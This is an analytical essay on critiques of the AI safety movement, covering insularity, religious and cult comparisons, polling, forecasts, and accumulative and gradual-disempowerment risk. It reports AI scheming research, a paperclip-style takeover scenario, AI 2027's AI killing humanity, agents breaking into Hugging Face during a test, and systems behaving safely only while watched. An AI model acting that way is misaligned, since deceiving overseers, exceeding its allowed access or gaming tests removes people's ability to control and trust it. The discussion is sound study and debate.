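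Transformer also quotes a paper that shows how insularity might distort a particular finding. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. Confirmation bias led some of the ape researchers to see more language in the animals' behaviour than was there. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping set of researchers who have argued that superintelligence could arrive soon, and they may be too quick to see scheming in behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for more careful experiments.

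This is a more useful criticism than Crawford's guess about motive because it points to results that others can recheck. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making such checks easier by requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). These rules would help outsiders challenge the beliefs of a group of friends, though they wouldn't prevent the group from holding them.

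Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, has a simpler objection. "How do you know how I feel?" he asked Transformer, speaking about a field in which brown people have little voice. Some insiders think widening the movement would be a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would take up causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres, and drop existential risk. He may be right about tactics, but if the field avoids widening for that reason, its members will keep hearing mostly from one another.

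### Who else is afraid?

Outsiders do rank extinction much lower. In a YouGov poll of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, 64% worried about losing jobs to AI and 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves. Worry about a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Transformer reports that the Seismic Foundation's research also put existential risk last, in every demographic group. Seismic's staff work on AI safety, so they are unlikely to have wanted that result.

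Crawford was therefore right that most people have other priorities. But the polls fit poorly with Crawford's explanation. If men feared superintelligence because they were afraid of losing their place at the top, men in general should share that fear, but they don't rank extinction high either. The worry is also not confined to a small group in California, since 27% of Americans share it, which would be roughly 70 million people. Many of them may have got it from films or from the AI safety movement itself, so their numbers don't show that the danger is real.

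Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to the Seismic research that Transformer cites. They may have good economic reasons, since a UN report found that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high potential for automation. Women are also the usual victims of sexual deepfakes. But this is concern about AI in general, and a woman who fears for her job may not be thinking about extinction.

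The sex difference fits a pattern psychologists call the "white male effect". In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white men in the United States rated many environmental and health hazards as less risky than women and non-white men did. About 30% of the white men accounted for most of the gap. They were better educated, richer and more conservative than everyone else, and they trusted institutions more. Affluent white men are therefore usually the most inclined to dismiss a danger, so those among them who fear superintelligence are an exception that their sex and race don't explain.

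Crawford could answer that white men may discount hazards that mostly harm other people, but take superintelligence seriously because it would harm them too. That would explain why men in AI safety worry about it, but not why Andreessen and LeCun, who would die in the same catastrophe, don't, or why many men worry less about AI than women do.

Evidence from other countries is patchier. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that the company's chatbot, Claude, held with users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Hope and alarm tended to occur in the same person. A software engineer in South Korea remarked that humanity "has never dealt with something smarter than itself", a concern similar to Bostrom's. A worker in the United States had lost a support job because their employer wanted to use AI instead. But the interviewees already used Claude and agreed to be interviewed,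 so we can't infer from them how common either fear is in South Korea or anywhere else.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Insiders and outsiders also disagree about how capable AI will soon become. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff what they expected, while the polling company Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The AI expectations gap*, and NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives further details.

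| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| Say a task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

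The last row suggests an innocent explanation for the others. Anthropic's staff use the most advanced models every day and find that these save them a lot of time, so they expect more from the next ones. Standpoint theory would predict this, except that here the insiders are the ones who can notice something early. The public may be moving toward their view, since 44% of respondents in a second poll in September expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

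People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they work with others who expect the same. Many also stand to gain financially if they are right. The survey can't separate the effects of experience, recruitment and self-interest, and all three probably contribute to their expectations.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among staff and the public. The staff differ from the public in what they expect AI to be able to do, but they draw much the same conclusion from their forecast as anybody else would. These questions are about work and science, so they don't show how either group would estimate the risk of extinction.

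The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check on the AI companies' views because many of its members work elsewhere. Its median date for AGI, assuming AGI comes this century, is 2050. That is much later than the mood at Anthropic suggests, although the comparison is imperfect because an AI could make a Nobel-level discovery well before it matched people at most tasks. If insularity has skewed any of the companies' views, it may be their sense of how soon these advances will come.

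But both this panel and the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed take the danger seriously, and the social habits of a few hundred people in Berkeley do not easily explain that.

### Values or forecasts?

If the fear came mainly from peculiar values, people who have it and people who don't should disagree mainly about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested something close to this in *Why They Disagree*. They used a group of language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists and technology executives, into premises. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about what causes what, definitions and value judgements. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which they contradicted each other.

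On existential risk, 87 of the conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The guests disagreed mostly over forecasts and claims about causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. On AI companions, the guests disagreed much more about values and about what counts as a genuine human connection.

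This counts against the idea that one has to be a longtermist or a transhumanist to be afraid. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because guests on a technology podcast are themselves a narrow group. If they all assume that society should build whatever it can, that assumption won't appear as a disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a larger share than for any other type of premise. A nurse or a trade unionist might have disputed some of those judgements.

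### What the field's make-up can explain

The make-up of the field probably explains which problems its researchers chose. In 2016, the year of Crawford's article, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set the technical agenda with five problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists as harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in how people reward them, the difficulty of supervising systems at scale, unsafe experimentation by a system that is still learning, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers worry about these problems when a machine might not do what its designer wants. None of the five covers a machine that harms other people by doing exactly what its owner wants, such as a program that a welfare office buys to cut off people's benefits. People who depend on welfare would probably have included that problem.

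The group's narrowness may also explain its preference for certain remedies. People who are good at mathematics and know the executives personally will tend to look for a technical solution or raise concerns privately. Ahmed told Overthink that the community rules out some solutions, including not using AI for certain things. Yudkowsky and Soares are exceptions, since they want governments to ban superintelligence altogether. But for years the field mostly avoided public campaigning, partly for fear that publicity would start a race, and Transformer argues that this left lobbyists and populists to fill the gap.

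Neglected harms illustrate the charge most clearly. Transformer names content moderators in Nairobi, who review traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, among the people already most affected by AI and least represented in AI safety. A researcher in Berkeley could learn about these workers in an afternoon, but would first have to think of looking into their situation.

Confidence is harder to judge. When all your friends put the chance of extinction at 20%, that figure starts to seem moderate and 1% seems eccentric. The same happens among people who think the idea is silly. A group's make-up can therefore push its estimates up or down without anyone noticing, so it is reasonable to trust an estimate less when it comes from a group that rarely hears objections.

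The field's make-up is a much less plausible explanation for the basic steps of the argument. The agent that kept going to where the coin used to be had learned the wrong goal, regardless of who observed it. Good and Wiener worried about such machines decades before effective altruism existed, and Hinton and Bengio spent their careers in mainstream AI research before they came to share this worry. They are also white men, but a critic who thinks this misled them still has to show which step of the argument they got wrong as a result.

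## The charge that fear of AI is a religion or a political cult

Some critics attribute the field's confidence to faith. Scholars of religion, journalists and sceptical programmers compare the fear of superintelligence to older beliefs about the end of the world. Investors and American officials call it a cult, and usually add that somebody profits from it. Both groups use a description of the people who are afraid as a reason to doubt them, which they can do without finding an error in the argument for extinction risk.

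### How the comparison with religion began

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, first studied people's hopes for AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argued that popular science books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow from Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists the beliefs they share: mind and body are separate, life in a slow and mortal body is a kind of exile, a glorious new world is coming, and people will enter it by leaving their bodies behind, in the AI version by uploading their minds into machines. This list describes Moravec and Kurzweil well but fits the fear of extinction badly, because people can object to being killed by a machine without feeling trapped in their bodies.

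Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer, compared the fear of AI to a religion in a 2016 talk in Zagreb subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He calls the fear "Religion 2.0". In his account, instead of starting with a belief in God, an atheist imagines people building something with God's powers, which will be kind if the programmers get it right and a devil if they don't. He adds that, as in other religions, believers have to act at once and need money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to readers in June.

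In *Are you feeling it?* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he conceded that it is "not exactly" one. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) gives the most detailed list of parallels. Thelot writes that most apocalyptic stories have six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, an intervention from above, and paradise. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

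### Testing the parallels

Unlike a prophet, who asks people to believe on authority, Bostrom and Häggström offer premises, and critics have attacked nearly all of them. Heaven has a better case against the tone of some insiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a 165-page manifesto in 2024 whose message, by Heaven's account, is that you either see what is coming or you don't. When Heaven suggested to David Krueger that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards", because he thinks the sceptics are denying the obvious. His answer doesn't settle much, since a believer could have given it as easily as a scientist.

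In the Book of Revelation, the end of the world separates the saved from the damned. The argument for extinction risk includes no such judgement, since a misaligned AI would kill the people who warned about it along with everyone else. The nearest equivalent is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes anyone who foresaw it and didn't help to build it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* points out that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on his blog for years. That does look like the behaviour of a sect, but the basilisk would give people a reason to build superintelligence, which Yudkowsky wants governments to forbid.

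Thelot casts the AI researcher as the saviour who aligns the machine just in time. Some companies do present themselves this way, and Ceglowski's joke that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman still applies. But the role doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody is close to being able to align a superintelligence. Thelot also suspects that only people with money would get into the digital heaven. That is a fair objection to Kurzweil's paradise, but it doesn't apply to the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

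The parallel with salvation is the weakest. Thelot writes that in both stories the catastrophe is necessary for paradise to arrive, but AI safety researchers who fear extinction think no paradise would follow it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, reverses the order. In the ending that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI first cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, because people have become an impediment. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, sees such warnings as faith in technology disguised as fear of it. Many people in the field do hope for a paradise run by aligned machines, but giving up that hope would not weaken their reasons to fear misaligned ones.

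The remaining charge is that believers keep postponing their predicted date, which would be a serious fault if critics could prove it. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Heaven reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in 2025, they pushed back their predictions of AGI instead of doubting it would come. He compares them with a community in Arizona, studied by Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University, whose members believed they were immortal. When some died, including two founders, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

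The comparison is unfair in one respect, because forecasters ought to move a date back after a disappointing result, whereas the immortals of Arizona changed nothing. Dates for AI have also moved earlier. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than those who answered the year before. In November 2026, just over a year after Heaven's article, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day after its release, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When Meta's chief AI officer then announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he sounded like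 a prophet, but he was reacting to a result that other people could check.

Company forecasts deserve more suspicion. A senior executive told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because recruits lose interest if it is any further off.

### Judging a fear by its shape

Ceglowski defends this kind of criticism in general. Suppose people in robes come to your door and persuade you, in an hour, that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the "inside view" means weighing their arguments. Taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the beads and the remote compound, and concluding that they are a cult, even if you can't refute anything they said. This is sensible advice for anyone who knows they are easily persuaded. Ceglowski got part of it from an essay by Scott Alexander, who now puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in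 five and one in three.

But the talk opens with a case in which the outside view would have failed. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They too lived in a remote compound and worried about the end of the world, but Ceglowski calls their concern legitimate. They were able to settle the question by calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence, which is as much a reason to distrust people who are certain of safety as people who are certain of doom.

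Like warnings about AI, warnings about nuclear war and climate change involve a sinful present, experts who foresee disaster and a last chance to repent, yet nuclear weapons exist and greenhouse gases warm the planet. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when pundits everywhere expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but weapons did become far more destructive, as the pundits predicted, and some of them foresaw the bombing of cities. Their fear also helped bring about the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. The essay argues that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply, but accepts that people should judge each prediction by its own reasoning.

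In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci draws the sceptical conclusion more directly, arguing that there is little reason to believe the latest apocalyptic vision when none has come true yet. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to look back on it. The record does show that people who predict famine or collapse by a certain date are often wrong, which is a reason to be wary of *AI 2027*. Geraci also grants that AI forecasters, unlike prophets who rely on visions, can point to measurable progress, though he doubts that it will continue for long enough.

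CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) also calls people who welcome superintelligence religious. It cites the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that nobody can stop superintelligent AI and that nothing human will survive it. The sociologist Kelly Joyce told Heaven that the public's trust in technology is a religion too. If the label fits people who fear AI, people who welcome it and the general public, it can't help anyone choose between their views.

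### The charge from investors and officials

Marc Andreessen made both charges in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of AI a millenarian cult and used the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain its political success. Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally at high prices. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are executives who want rules that protect them from competition. He suspected that researchers paid to worry about AI were bootleggers too.

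This theory is better than simple deception because it explains how a sincere movement can serve a cynical one. But a bootlegger benefits only from a ban that leaves him in business. Rules that burden start-ups might benefit a large AI company, whereas a halt to building superintelligence would end its most important project.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his fear of AI.

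Peter Thiel had meanwhile made the religious charge literal. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's institute, but by late 2023 he was reportedly warning Sam Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", according to MIT Technology Review. Thiel's underlying worry is that a ruler could use fear of catastrophe to win power over the whole world. That is a reasonable worry about any treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere, but superintelligence could still be dangerous even if such a treaty is frightening.

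Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the president into the argument. On 14 September, Donald Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He was still dismissing it a week later, as Raw Story reported in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Trump said the same people had warned about climate change. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Both men are making Geraci's argument from failed prophecies in plainer words, and Trump applies it to climate change as well as AI.

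The Defense Department joined in when the X account of its research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). Emil Michael, who runs the office, told Fox News that people with "death-cult-like philosophies" were part of a "coordinated campaign to scare people" for the benefit of "some of these incumbents". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In June the same account had advertised quantum computing with slogans from QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret war on a cabal of paedophiles, according to Mother Jones' *The Defense Department is posting QAnon memes* (2026).

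Some of the campaign had nothing to do with AI. Mother Jones describes a New York Post story about Nate Soares's girlfriend, a sex writer, that barely mentioned his work.

Trump and Michael also contradict each other. Michael thinks the fear helps established companies, and he takes this as a sign of a plot. Trump, in a post quoted by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he took such calls as a sign of a hoax. But if strict rules would bankrupt the companies, their leaders are probably not asking for them out of greed.

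Trump later softened his position. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

### The same suspicion on the left

Left-wing critics say many of the same things about who profits. The Contrarian compares AI companies to cult leaders who made money from predicting an apocalypse, and adds that a slowdown might give some of the companies time to increase profits before selling shares. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses insiders of wanting people to accept AI as inevitable, so that nobody asks whether to build it. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute also think talk of superintelligence serves the industry.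 Almost none of these critics shares Andreessen's conclusion.

| Critic | Who gains from the fear, in the critic's view | What the critic wants |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Executives who want protection from competitors | Companies free to build AI as fast as they can |
| Sacks | Anthropic | Fewer state laws |
| Michael | "Incumbents" | American dominance in AI |
| The Contrarian | Companies raising money or about to sell shares | Regulation, and attention to what companies are doing now |
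| Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group | "Self-interested billionaires" who want to write the rules | Strict regulation |

In a statement quoted by Truthout, Greer told the public not to trust anything the billionaires say, but to take seriously that their technology is dangerous. She can hold both views because she doesn't rely on the billionaires for her opinion of the technology. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead. Others on the left simply believe the warning. Common Dreams reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants to ban superintelligence and that Bernie Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of the risk.

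Andreessen and Greer both think extinction warnings help large companies, but Andreessen concludes that governments should regulate less and Greer that they should regulate more. Since they share that premise, their disagreement must come from their views on the dangers of AI and on whether governments or markets are better at controlling companies. Showing that a warning serves Anthropic therefore leaves most of the argument about regulation unresolved.

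The test of financial interest also has to apply to people who deny the danger. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and The New Republic reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss someone's view, we would have to dismiss these denials along with the warnings, and we would be no closer to knowing how dangerous AI is.

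### Pinker on safety and doom

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the prediction of extinction but not safety work. The subtitle of his essay, published in Quillette on 23 November 2026, refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Scott Alexander had earlier challenged him to debate in public for money, and Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He notes that when *AI 2027* came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for their scenario's breakthrough, and that 2027 was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later.

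In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it doesn't bring a wish to dominate anyone. He also thought engineers would not give a machine control of the world without testing it. He saw making AI safe as part of making it work, just as making sure a bridge stays up is part of designing it.

He also thinks predictions of doom do harm. A passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. Despair may well make some people turn inward like this, but the panic of September 2026 led Sanders to start drafting a bill.

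This scepticism is more useful than calling the fear a cult, because it gives the other side an argument to answer. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that an AI could seek power without any wish to dominate. The two sides disagree less about testing than they seem to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a cybersecurity test, which Pinker could fairly call a failure of ordinary engineering that better engineering can fix. But ordinary engineering has never had to deal with a system that might notice it is being tested and behave safely only until the test ends.

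## Where the critics and AI safety researchers agree and differ

Pinker accepts safety work but rejects the prediction of doom. Several other writers don't think people have to choose between worrying about extinction and worrying about the harm AI already does, though the public debate is usually framed that way. Some of them think present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe. Others doubt that superintelligence is coming but still think the companies pursuing it are dangerous.

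### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by one superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many smaller disruptions that weaken society over years, until a shock it might once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most of the literature considers only decisive catastrophes. Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

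Kasirzadeh's decisive scenario is Bostrom's paperclip maker. The AI needs computing power to plan its production, so it acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring everything else. It spreads through the economy into factories and power grids, and overcomes the people who try to stop it. Each gain makes it harder to stop, so nothing limits it the way starvation limits predators that eat too many of their prey. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a similar machine that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

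In the accumulative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals control huge networks of hijacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Propaganda has left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

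Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis becomes global. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from COVID-19. Kasirzadeh's weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms are catastrophic but not existential, is much easier to believe.

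*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, where unreliable electricity would make it hard to run data centres.

The two kinds of risk call for different rules. Kasirzadeh proposes that governments control the most advanced AI centrally, somewhat as they control nuclear weapons, and that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. If this is right, some work on surveillance and disinformation also reduces existential risk, and Hinton was too quick to call Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious". But that shouldn't be the only reason to value such work, since a program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits is unjust even if it never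 brings down a government.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control of its future while every AI system does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, and it deals mainly with companies, voters and tax collectors. The argument comes from within AI safety, since the paper's co-authors include David Krueger, who told Heaven that AI sceptics were denying the obvious.

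In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. People would lose their wages and have less say over what the economy produces.

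Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who impoverishes the population soon runs out of money. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or similar sources and so can ignore its citizens. An automated security force would also make it harder for citizens to rebel.

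Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology, it could survive without living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it. They would need the government to stay on their side just as it had less reason to. Meanwhile, the companies could use their new wealth to lobby for even less regulation, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People might end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

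Kulveit and colleagues concede a lot to the critics with this argument. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute complain that talk of superintelligence hides the power of companies, and in their account corporate power is one of the main causes of the catastrophe. But the two sides disagree about how well institutions serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues describe present institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want, while Gebru or Crary would ask which people, since a content moderator in Nairobi may already feel disempowered.

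People who become economically useless also wouldn't necessarily lose their political power. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to offend them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But they don't prove that institutions would survive if hardly anybody worked, because pensioners and Norwegians still live in societies that run on human labour.

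Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect most of these limits to be stopgaps, since a country that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

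### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the forecast of superintelligence without accusing anyone of ideology. They do so by comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform work, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

Their main reason is that a better model doesn't change the world by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to adapt to it. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and redesign the factory around an assembly line (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be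 left for us to work on?*).

They also regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In their view, human ability depends on tools as well as brains, so people who use AI will keep improving too. They therefore make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

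Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The history of electricity is evidence mainly against the third claim. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that resists its makers, because such a system wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it.

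In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this claim, because OpenAI's agents did the damage while the company was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving thousands of agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment. The claim would then hold, but regulators would have to watch what happens inside laboratories.

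Narayanan has since qualified the argument. According to the 2025 guide, it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a keynote talk in July 2026, Narayanan said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as an example. He was not very worried about that possibility, and still thought that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and welcomed research on them. He and Bengio now seem to disagree more about what is likely than about what is worth studying.

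The reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI the same kind of technology as older inventions. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark of Anthropic likewise thinks that if AI advances as far as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as normal (Clark, 2026). Both replies depend on a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor don't share.

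The forecast matters because the wrong policy could be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse. In that case, they say, AI's drawbacks, such as inequality, would probably resemble those of earlier technologies. But resilience might not be enough for a society to survive a hostile superintelligence. Each side has to decide which mistake would be worse before it can tell which policy is more cautious.

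### The harm in chasing a fairy tale

Cal Newport also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence, and he does blame ideology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written just after Coxon's resignation, he said that nobody knows how to make such a machine and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the companies' hope that their models will invent better ones, saying futurists have been peddling that idea since the 1960s.

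Newport's main worry is that people who believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's fate care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face attack. Millions of programmers use AI agents with few problems, but OpenAI removed restrictions from its agents, gave them dangerous abilities and released many of them into a poorly secured environment to get a high score on a hacking test. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on a motorway, hoping that one finishes a navigation challenge before it crashes.

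He acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted to impress investors before selling shares, but his sources inside the industry have persuaded him that conviction explains more of its recklessness than money does. This is an unusual functional critique of the belief in superintelligence, because he thinks the believers are sincere and that their belief makes them more dangerous.

Newport is less convincing about how far away superintelligence is. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about ten weeks after his essay. The proof is a reason to be less sure about what language models can't do, though it doesn't refute him, because a machine can be superb at mathematics and still be unable to run a company or design its successor. His case for government intervention doesn't depend on his being right about this, and it would be stronger if he has underestimated the technology. He wants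 governments to intervene because he considers the people in charge "far too weird" to act reasonably, and he argues that restraining them would leave other kinds of AI free to advance.

### What counts as AI safety

The two sides disagree partly about which research counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. This definition includes both a study of why face-recognition software led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams and a study of whether a future system might resist being switched off.

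Many safety researchers say they accept a broad definition of "AI safety", something like preventing harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these researchers often reserve the term for preventing catastrophes, or for a branch of engineering, and treat bias and privacy as side issues. A field's boundaries influence who gets grants, whom researchers read and whom legislators invite to speak. If "AI safety" in practice means preventing extinction, a government that consults "safety experts" may never hear from anyone who studies harms such as wrongful arrests.

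A broader definition would make that omission harder to defend, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but someone who expects superintelligence in five years will judge those merits very differently from someone who thinks it is a fantasy. Critics might also fear that the better-funded part of a merged field would set priorities for the whole field.

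### Three stories about risk

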